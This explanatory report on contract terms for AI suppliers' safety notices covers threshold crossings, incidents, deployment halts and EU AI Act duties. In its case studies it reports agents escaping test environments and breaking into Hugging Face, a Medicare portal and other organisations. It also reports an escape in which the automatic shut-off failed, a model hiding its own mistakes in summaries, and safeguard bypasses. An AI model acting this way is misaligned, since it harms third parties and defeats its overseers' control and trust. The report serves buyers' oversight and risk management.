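# AI Suppliers' Safety Disclosures in Procurement: Contract Terms on Threshold Notices and Deployment Halts

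## How AI developers set safety thresholds and what their customers see

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence buy access to a model that another company trained, either directly or as part of another product. That company (the *model developer*) decides which of the model's abilities count as too dangerous, how to test for them, and when to restrict the model or keep it off the market. The organisation that pays for the service (the *buyer*) has no part in those decisions, though its own work may stop because of them. A buyer can respond with contract terms on safety disclosure, which require the supplier to tell the buyer about specified events involving the model and set out who may or must stop the service when those events occur.

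### Who stands between the buyer and the model

A customer's contract is often with a company other than the model's developer. The supplier may be a cloud host that runs the model on its own servers and rents out access, a reseller that sells licences, or an application vendor that sells a product built around the model, such as a tool that summarises medical notes. A company can fill several of these roles, and buyers can get the same model through several routes. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the planned routes included ChatGPT subscriptions, OpenAI's own API (the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model) and the clouds of Microsoft and Amazon.

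The *supplier* is whichever company signs the contract with the buyer. A bank that subscribes to ChatGPT has the developer as its supplier. A clinic that buys the note-summarising tool has a contract with the vendor, which may have one with a cloud host, which in turn has one with the developer. News of a failed safety test starts with the developer, and no company in the chain has to pass it on unless a contract or a law requires it. Lawyers use the term *flow-down* for a clause that requires a supplier to impose the same duty on the companies it depends on.

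Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that other people can then use and modify the model without the developer's oversight. If a vendor runs a downloaded copy on its own servers, the developer cannot switch it off and may not know that the vendor exists.

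### Frontier safety frameworks and system cards

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as severe risks, how it tests for them and how it will respond. The evaluation group METR compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards for models in use. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a developer with a framework has said when it would halt deployment or development.

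OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas, including cybersecurity. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

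OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached this level. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because some of those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones, on which Astra far outperformed its predecessor. OpenAI also had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system. In response, the company delayed some of the development and release work, added new training and monitoring, and limited who could use the strongest cyber functions.

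OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, describes deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. It also says that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. The crossing therefore has no natural date. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), reported that OpenAI had paused some work in August because of what Astra might be able to do, weeks before the company declared that the model had crossed the threshold. If a contract requires notice within ten days of "the crossing", the parties can disagree in good faith about when the ten days began.

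The other document a customer can read is the *system card*, a report on one model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer usually publishes when it releases the model. OpenAI deferred the details of Astra's safety tests to a card due at launch, and on launch day it also published a shorter *Safety overview* (2026). A buyer signing a year-long contract in the spring had no card for a model released in September, and a card written for launch day describes the safeguards as they were on that day.

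Much of the information that would most help a buyer stays inside the company. OpenAI records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold". Those conditions would help a buyer understand why the service might change. When an incident meets the legal criteria for reporting, OpenAI commits to informing the "appropriate authorities" and considers whether other outreach is advisable, but that commitment does not include telling customers.

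### Five meanings of "threshold breach"

People use "threshold breach" for at least five different events, which differ in who can detect them and whether anyone has done anything wrong. A contract that treats them all the same will handle some of them badly.

A *threshold crossing* is a finding that a model has reached a risk or capability level that the developer named in advance. Astra's Critical rating is one example. Such a finding does not break a promise, because the framework's drafters expected such findings and wrote it to deal with them. A suitable contract term would require the supplier to notify the customer of a crossing and describe the safeguards that followed. A clause that made every crossing a breach of contract would penalise developers for testing carefully and for adding safeguards as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that three leading developers strengthened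 their safeguards in 2025 because tests could not exclude that new models might help someone make biological weapons. A supplier that faced damages for such a decision would have a reason to test less thoroughly.

A *framework deviation* occurs when a developer fails to do what its own framework says it will do. For example, it might skip a test or release a model before the safeguards are ready. This can happen even if the model has not become more capable. The buyer wants a promise that the developer will follow its framework, a duty to disclose any deviation, and a remedy. The duty to disclose matters most because outsiders will rarely spot a deviation unaided.

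*Safeguard degradation* is a change or failure that makes a model's protective measures materially weaker. For example, someone may publish a trick that gets past the filters, or an update may make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Safeguards sometimes fail even when they haven't degraded. Developers stack several layers so that one can fail without harm, but Bengio and colleagues found that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got through about half the time. A single successful attack is therefore weak evidence of degradation, and a notice clause needs a baseline. Published figures can supply one. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A contract could require notice, and a repair by a set date, if such a figure fell below an agreed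 level. However, OpenAI owns the test, so the buyer would have to take the new figure on trust or pay someone to check it.

A *safety incident* is an event in which a model causes or nearly causes harm, or acts outside its authorised scope, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Buyers need the fastest notice of incidents, help with their own investigations, and often a right to suspend use at once. Contracts also need to define incidents carefully. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the Hugging Face attack had security consequences for a third party, whereas a separate episode looked to OpenAI like a research finding. A clause limited to "security incidents" might cover the attack but not the other episode, which the supplier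 could then leave unreported in good faith. OpenAI has since published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, for disclosing unexpected or concerning model behaviour. It has described the audience for earlier findings of this sort as researchers, AI developers, policymakers and the general public, so customers see them at the same time as everyone else.

The fifth meaning is a limit that a buyer sets for its own use, independently of the developer's policies. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort incoming claims and decides that it can tolerate two misrouted claims in a hundred. No developer's framework contains that number, and a routine update could raise the error rate to five in a hundred without the developer regarding it as a safety matter. The insurer needs a performance term that sets an agreed measure on its own claims, requires advance warning of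 model changes so that it can test again, and gives it the right to stop using the service when the limit is passed. The insurer also has to measure the error rate itself, because nobody else can.

These events can overlap. If a filter promised in the supplier's safety framework fails for a week and a criminal exploits the gap, the failure involves a safeguard degradation, a framework deviation and a safety incident, each with its own notice period. A well-drafted contract makes all three notice duties apply, so the supplier cannot classify the failure as only the least serious of them.

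### What stops, and who notices

A *halt* is any stop or restriction of a model for safety reasons. The word covers actions with very different effects on a customer.

| Kind of halt | What the developer does | What a customer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Paused training | Stops training or testing a model for a time | Usually nothing; perhaps a later launch |
| Shelved release | Holds back a model it had planned to launch | A missing product, which matters to anyone who planned around it |
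| Restricted features | Blocks some functions or reserves them for approved users | Refusals, delays, tasks that stop midway |
| Suspension of a live service | Cuts off access to a model in use, for a time | Everything built on the model fails until a substitute takes over |
| Permanent withdrawal | Removes the model for good | The same failure, followed by a move to another model |

Training pauses attract headlines but affect customers least. OpenAI's pause in training and evaluation in September 2026 lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家, and live services could continue on models already released. A pause also need not mean that something went wrong. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed the first stage of training for new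 models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. A buyer who demands notice of every pause will receive many notices about models it does not use.

A shelved release affects a buyer differently if its plans depend on the next model. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Buyers may not get a date in advance even for a release that goes ahead. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI declined to give a specific time frame for Astra, which launched two days later.

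Restrictions are the halts that customers are likely to meet in daily work, and they can be hard to recognise. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and some with no obvious link to cybersecurity. When the monitor for unauthorised behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops. Customers whose software runs unattended, who often have the most at stake, may therefore see only an unexplained failure. If an application vendor sits between OpenAI and the buyer, the buyer may not learn that a safety system caused the failure. The contract has to specify whether a stopped task counts as a halt that requires notice.

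Suspension and withdrawal do the most damage to a buyer. Researchers have long treated them as part of a developer's emergency planning. *Deployment corrections* (2023) explored contingency plans for dangerous models that have already reached users. Such a stop could be very quick. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now cut off further output from its research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. A comparable stop on a live service would leave no time for advance notice, so the buyer would need its *fallback* (an earlier model, another supplier or a manual process) ready beforehand.

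### From public policy to a promise owed to one buyer

A buyer has reason to seek contract terms even when a developer has published its policy, because the policy states only what the company intends, and the company can normally change it. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) called its Preparedness Framework "a living document". The same year, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had reserved the option to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not rise. In August 2026 the company began rewriting its rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The revision may well make the rules stricter, but OpenAI did not need its customers' consent for it.

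Public statements can still have legal consequences. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and announced the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He alleges that the company's safety promises were deceptive, and he wants a court to order changes and take away the profits from those practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* explains that the case rests partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law and disputes public assurances that OpenAI tested its models under strict controls. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Because the state is suing on the public's behalf, a win would not in itself give any particular customer a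 warning, a refund or a working substitute.

A contract creates a duty to a particular buyer, who can enforce it. For a safety policy to create such a duty, it generally has to be part of what the two parties agreed, though legal systems differ. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, states that if the remaining risk is too high, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". This describes OpenAI's own practice. In a contract, the supplier would promise not to provide the buyer with a model whose risk the developer has judged unacceptable, and to tell the buyer within a fixed time if it learns that it has done so.

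The contract should also identify the document by title, version and date, because OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks, and the cyber capability labeled Critical in one appears in the other, in almost the same words, as Tier 3. It should specify what happens when the developer revises the text, for example that a weaker version does not apply to the buyer until the buyer has had notice and a chance to leave. It should also set a consequence if the developer fails to comply, because a promise without one is hard to distinguish from the public policy it replaced.

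A supplier that did not build the model is in a harder position because it would be vouching for another company's conduct. It can state facts it has checked, such as the date the developer published the model's system card, and it can promise to pass on whatever it learns. It will hesitate to make promises about the developer's future conduct unless the developer has made the same promises to it.

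A developer that signs a clause promising to follow its safety framework still keeps a good deal of freedom, because the framework uses words like "acceptable" and "sufficiently", and applying them is largely a matter of judgement. Buyers can rely more on terms that depend on facts and dates, such as whether the developer has made a finding, when it made it, and which model the buyer was using at the time.

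## Deciding which events a buyer needs to hear about

A buyer can decide which events its supplier must report by asking what it would do on the day it was notified of each kind. If it would close a connection, move to its fallback or warn its own customers, it needs to know at once. If it would rerun some tests or revise a risk assessment, the news can wait for the supplier's regular report, which might be quarterly. If it would do nothing, it doesn't need the notice. A buyer that asks for "all safety events" instead will get either a flood of notices or an argument about what the phrase covers. The incidents, restrictions and withdrawals of 2026 are useful test cases because journalists, a parliamentary inquiry and the companies themselves have since pieced together much of who knew what, and when.

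### Break-ins that came to light late

In June 2026 OpenAI set an internal agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser) to research public spending on medicines. The agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and opened files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. It dates the break-in to the early hours of 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States, the date most other accounts give). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. The prime minister told the public in late September.

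The email went to a public address for cybersecurity tips, and nobody at the agency saw it until the following afternoon. Staff took four more days to confirm the flaw, and they took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September. The flaw stayed open for 88 days after the agent used it, and OpenAI knew about it at least 29 days before the agency did. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. But the agent needed no account or password to get in, so anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

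Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had delayed its notice because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The agency could check its own server within days once it had read the email, and it could have done so in August. Waiting does have some merit in general, since some early warnings will turn out to be nothing and each one takes up the recipient's time. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's message. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI now undertakes to notify affected parties immediately and to follow up with regular updates.

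The agent did not reach the portal through any service that Services Australia had bought, so a buyer's list should include any entry by the developer's models into the buyer's systems, whether or not a purchased service was involved. The supplier should have to send a notice even if it considers the entry minor. Services Australia's own staff first marked the incident as "low" impact, but when the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI's email, the government set up a taskforce to investigate.

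Other cases from the summer show that the developer may not be the first to learn of an incident or disclose it. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI acknowledged some later incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had reported them, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April.

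By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of such incidents and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for more. An organisation that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its systems were unaffected or the developer has not yet searched the relevant logs. Anthropic gave the Australian inquiry a more useful answer, that it was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites. A buyer can ask for the same statement about its own systems and for the period the search covered.

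The buyer should also ask its other technology vendors to tell it about any intrusion, since the AI developer may leave that to them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that where agents had found vulnerabilities in other companies it "will be their call to disclose or not". If an agent breaks into a payroll provider, the provider's customers will probably have to rely on the provider to tell them.

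### Private notice and publication

OpenAI released its scheme for reporting misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the model's developer or user intended) on 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where it may have to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that these go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible", which would explain why the first batch of reports left out the Medicare breach.

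That order makes sense for publication, because publicly describing an unrepaired security flaw can lead others to exploit it. Services Australia's security chief wanted OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. Privately warning the affected organisation carries much less of that risk, and that organisation needs the warning sooner than anyone else. So a buyer should not accept a developer's publication schedule as a substitute for notice, and it may want a say in when the developer publishes.

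Most buyers will be using a model that misbehaved somewhere else, rather than owning the system that an agent broke into, and the published reports often reach them late. The earliest of OpenAI's first six cases dated from October 2025, eleven months before publication. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had often waited to collect several findings into one report or had saved them for a new model's system card. One of the six cases concerned GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, which during training had altered summaries in ways that hid its mistakes from users.

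How much that finding matters depends on how the buyer uses the summaries. A consultant who checks each one against the original document loses little by learning of it a month later. A company whose software acts on the summaries unattended would want to check a sample the same day for errors that the model had covered up. Since OpenAI observed the behaviour in training, either buyer would also need to know whether it had appeared in the released version, and a supplier can answer that only if the developer has tested for it. OpenAI cautions that the six reports describe single instances and do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs, so they give a buyer a reason to test but do not provide an error rate for a risk assessment.

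### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, it received a government order barring foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

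The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall. It tested other models, several weaker, and found that they could produce the same results. A contract that required notice only when "the developer determines that a model is unsafe" would not have covered the best-known suspension of the year, because Anthropic had not judged Fable 5 unsafe. A buyer needs notice of any halt to a model it uses, whoever ordered it and whether or not the supplier agrees.

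Customers had no warning, and no contract clause could have given them one, because Anthropic had none itself. A supplier can still use a same-day notice to tell customers how they are affected. Anthropic stated in its notice that access to its other models would continue, so customers knew on Friday evening that they could switch to an older Claude model without looking for a new supplier.

The damage seems to have been modest. The research firm Gartner (2026) noted that Fable 5 had been live for only three days, too short a time for many organisations to have come to depend on it. The same order against a model that had run in customers' products for a year would have done far more damage. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish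 users' nationality. A buyer with staff in several countries would want any notice of this kind to specify which of its users the order covers.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers began to get the model back on 1 July, but not all at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave that date for the company's own products, while for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds Anthropic promised access only "as quickly as possible". Some US organisations had already regained Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. A buyer that gets its model through a cloud host needs the date for that route, which the developer's announcement may not include.

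The model that came back also behaved differently. Anthropic had added a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks those that look dangerous, and acknowledged that it would block more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8 instead, and the user is notified. The testing group BridgeMind reran its coding benchmark and saw the debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9, which it attributed to tasks going to Opus 4.8, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. Nobody has independently verified those figures. Even if the real drop was smaller, a buyer that had approved Fable 5 in June could no longer assume in July that Fable 5 was answering every request. When a supplier notifies buyers that a suspended model is returning, it should therefore explain what has changed, early enough for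 them to test the model before switching back.

When it launched Fable, Anthropic introduced a requirement to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get past the safeguards, and it conceded that the policy had real downsides with customers. A law firm that has promised its clients that no supplier will retain their documents would need to know about this policy before sending any.

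### Astra's rating and the successor that stayed in the laboratory

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI determined on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, 25 days before it rated the model Critical. After the 7 August determination, OpenAI extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra that involved tools. No buyer's service stopped, because no buyer had built anything on the model before its release on 3 September.

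The restrictions at launch affected customers more than the rating did. A security company that had planned to probe its clients' defences with Astra needed to know about the limits on Astra's cyber functions before it signed those clients. An office that wanted better meeting minutes could have read about the rating months later without losing anything. Buyers with long automated tasks outside security fall between these two cases, and need to hear about Astra's safety checks before they move those tasks to it.

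A threshold crossing would be more urgent if customers were already using the model. Developers keep testing models after release, and a new finding could lead them to add safeguards mid-contract. The buyer would then need one notice covering both the finding and the resulting changes, preferably before the changes took effect.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra harmed customers less. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and news that it was holding the model back came on 28 September. That could hurt a vendor that had promised its clients a feature for the winter, or a buyer that had let its contract for another model run out. Such customers have a good case for prompt notice when the date slips, provided they have told the supplier about their plans, because otherwise the supplier cannot know that they are waiting.

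### Pauses that may or may not reach the live service

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network restriction and reached the public internet. By 27 September the press was reporting that OpenAI had stopped that run and paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the pause would end once OpenAI had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system again to look for further gaps. It was OpenAI's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

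Inference means running a trained model to get answers, which is the service customers pay for. When OpenAI paused some inference after the Hugging Face attack, it limited the pause to its research clusters, according to Help Net Security. The September sentence did not mention that limit. A company whose software used an OpenAI model to search the web or update records could reasonably have wondered whether its service was about to stop. The accounts from IANS and NDTV Profit mention no loss of service for paying customers, and the pause ended after 11 days. Still, a buyer with a live product should not have to rely on press reports to learn that its service is unaffected. One line from the supplier saying which paid services, if any, the pause affected would have been enough.

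The incident behind the pause deserves more of a buyer's attention than the pause itself. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe enough to continue, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. NDTV Profit reports that the automatic shut-off did not work and that staff stopped the run manually two and a half hours after the alert. In August, the company had said that for likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expected its teams to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that category, OpenAI took five times as long to stop the run as its own rule allowed.

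No customer could have seen that from outside. If the same monitoring also protects the service a buyer uses, an assumption the buyer was unknowingly relying on has failed, and the buyer needs to hear soon enough to reduce its own agents' access. If the weakness was confined to the training network, a paragraph in the next regular report is enough.

### Cut-offs for commercial reasons

Suppliers also withdraw models for reasons unrelated to safety. After SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes software for programmers, OpenAI notified Cursor on 28 August that it intended to end the company's access to OpenAI's models, and proposed 12 November as the last day. That gave Cursor 76 days to find and test a replacement, whereas Fable 5's customers had none in June.

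Commercial changes can be abrupt too. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic included it in ordinary subscriptions for only one week, up to half of each user's weekly limit. After that, subscribers would have to buy credits. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that Anthropic had originally promised two weeks, and that it moved the deadline from 8 July to 12 July after complaints. A team that had budgeted for the subscription price had a few days to decide whether to pay for credits or return to an older model.

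A commercial cut-off and a safety halt affect the buyer in much the same way, since either one forces it to move its work to another model. But the supplier chooses the date of a commercial cut-off and can nearly always give notice of it. A contract should therefore require a long notice period for commercial withdrawals and make the supplier state its reason. Otherwise a supplier that wanted to drop an unprofitable model quickly could describe the decision as a precaution. The notice also has to reach people who use the model through another company's product. Programmers at a bank that uses Cursor have no contract with OpenAI, so they depend on Cursor to tell them which model the product will use in December.

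### Sorting events by urgency

Most of the differences in these cases come from three features of the buyer's use. The first is whether a person checks the model's output before it takes effect. The second is whether the buyer has a product or process that stops when the model stops. The third is how much the model can access, since an agent that can use the buyer's files and accounts can do damage that a drafting assistant cannot. A buyer may need different notices for different uses of the same model, so it helps to go through the list once for each use.

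Buyers should avoid marking every event as urgent. Katy Gallagher, the Australian minister responsible for Services Australia, said the inbox that received OpenAI's warning was prone to hoaxes and that staff checked it once a day, according to Tom's Hardware. A contact who receives 40 urgent notices a year about models the organisation does not use will soon give new notices just as little attention.

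A buyer whose vendor runs a downloaded open-weight model should also ask who would send the notices. The vendor has to watch for news of incidents and pass it on. This matters because OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in the Hugging Face attack.

In the table, "at once" means as soon as the supplier knows, even if the facts are incomplete. Where the supplier controls the timing, it means before the change takes effect.

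| Event | Notify at once | Notify in the regular report | No notice needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's models enter the buyer's systems or data | Every buyer, because the way in may still be open | Follow-up findings, once the buyer has closed the hole | Never |
| A model the buyer uses causes harm or exceeds its scope elsewhere | Buyers whose agents act unattended with similar access, so that they can restrict it | Buyers whose staff check the output before using it | Buyers that use unrelated models |
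| Suspension or withdrawal of a live model, whoever orders it | Buyers with a product or process that runs on it, because they must switch | Buyers whose staff can pick another model and carry on | Buyers that do not use the model |
| Return of a suspended model | Buyers whose software would switch back automatically, because the model may behave differently | Buyers that use it for occasional drafting | Buyers that have moved away for good |
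| New limits on features, or stricter safety checks | Security firms, coding teams and buyers with long unattended tasks, because their work may stop midway | Buyers with general office use, who can rephrase a refused request | Buyers that never use the restricted function |
| Longer retention of customer data | Buyers that send confidential material, because they may break promises to their own clients | Buyers that send only public material | Buyers that do not use the model |
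| A threshold crossing | Buyers already running the model, if new safeguards will change the service | Buyers that plan to adopt the model or keep a risk file on it | Buyers with no plans to use the model |
| A framework deviation, or a failed assumption in a safety case | Buyers whose live service depends on the safeguard that failed | Other users of the same developer's models, as evidence of how it works | Buyers with no connection to the developer |
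| A pause in training or evaluation | Buyers with live products, if the wording could cover paid services, even if only to say that it does not | Buyers waiting for the next model, if its date may move | Everyone else, because current models keep running |
| A shelved release | Buyers that have told the supplier of a dated plan to move to the model | Buyers with a general interest in upgrading | Buyers content with their present model |
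| A commercial cut-off or a new charging scheme | Buyers that must move or find the money, including customers of an affected vendor | Buyers with light use, if the change affects only the price | Buyers that do not use the model |

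## Finding out what the law already makes suppliers report

Several laws already require AI developers and vendors to report some of the events a buyer cares about. Most of those reports go to a regulator, which usually has no duty to share them with customers. Knowing the rules still helps buyers, because they don't need to bargain for information a supplier already owes them, and a supplier that must write a report for a regulator can hardly object that a version for customers would be too much work.

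The few legal duties to inform customers come from the European Union. Its AI Act entitles companies that build products on a model to documentation, and from December 2027 it will entitle users of certain high-risk systems to some warnings. A separate EU law requires banks and other financial firms to include supplier notice requirements in their contracts. The American state laws on advanced models rely on reports to state offices and on publication, so they give customers no more information than the public gets.

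### Roles and dates in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A *provider* puts a model or system on the market under its own name, and a *deployer* uses a system in its own work. When a clinic buys a tool that summarises medical notes, the model developer is the provider of the model, the vendor is the provider of the tool, and the clinic is the deployer. The vendor is also a *downstream provider*, because it builds on someone else's model. A buyer that builds its own product on a developer's API is a downstream provider too, and the Act entitles it to more information than the clinic gets.

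A buyer can also become a provider without meaning to. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, an organisation takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants may therefore have to send the authorities the reports it expected its supplier to file. The original provider then has to help, for example by describing known limitations and failure modes. It doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, so the employer should look for such a statement before setting up the chatbot.

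The high-risk duties do not apply yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Enforcement of those rules began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

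The Omnibus took effect only days before the old high-risk deadline. A buyer whose supplier had promised "all notices required by applicable law" would have expected the high-risk notices in August 2026 and then had to wait another 16 months. A buyer can avoid this by writing the duty into the contract in full, with its own start date.

### Documents for companies that build on a model

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep two sets of documents. The first covers how the developer trained and tested the model, including evaluation results, and goes on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The second goes to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, and must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and enough information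 to meet their own legal duties. The article doesn't mention evaluation results for this second set, and it protects trade secrets there. A vendor could therefore receive all the information the article requires without seeing how the model scored on a test of its hacking ability.

Developers can use a voluntary code, the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), to show that they comply. Those that sign must publish a contact for requests and answer a downstream provider's necessary follow-up questions within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. That is quick enough for a vendor choosing a model, but of little help to one whose product has just stopped working. Signatories must also update the documents when the model changes and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. In a later dispute over what the developer had disclosed,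 the vendor can ask for the version in force at the time.

The clinic has no right to these documents, but it can make its vendor promise to request them and share what it learns. Some vendors will have nothing to share, because Article 53 exempts open-source models from both sets of documents unless they pose *systemic risk*, the Act's category for the most capable models.

Where a product is high-risk, Article 25 goes further and requires a written agreement between the product's provider and any company that supplies a model or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that this covers suppliers of inputs as well as the companies that operate high-risk systems. The duty also applies to developers who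 release a general-purpose model under an open licence, though it is hard to see how they would reach an agreement with a vendor they don't know about.

The buyer is not a party to that agreement and can't enforce it. But the buyer can ask the vendor to confirm that the agreement exists and covers incidents and withdrawals, since Article 25 leaves the details to the two companies. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which buyers could compare with their vendor's agreement.

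Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules for general-purpose models risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how a vendor can complain to the Commission if it believes a developer has withheld documents. The vendor has to identify itself, explain why it counts as a downstream provider and support its allegation. An organisation that only uses a finished product does not qualify, so the clinic would have to persuade its vendor to complain.

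### Warnings about high-risk systems

*Article 20* of the EU AI Act contains the Act's clearest duty to warn customers. If a provider has reason to think that its high-risk system does not conform to the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. The article doesn't say how many days the provider has to inform them, so a buyer that wants a fixed deadline has to put one in the contract.

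Article 20 also requires notice only when a system is out of conformity. If the vendor of a tool for screening job applicants finds that an update makes it reject older candidates more often, the tool is probably out of conformity, and the vendor would have to inform the employers that use it. But if the developer of the underlying model finds that the model has crossed a cyber threshold, the screening tool may still conform, in which case Article 20 would not require notice to those employers.

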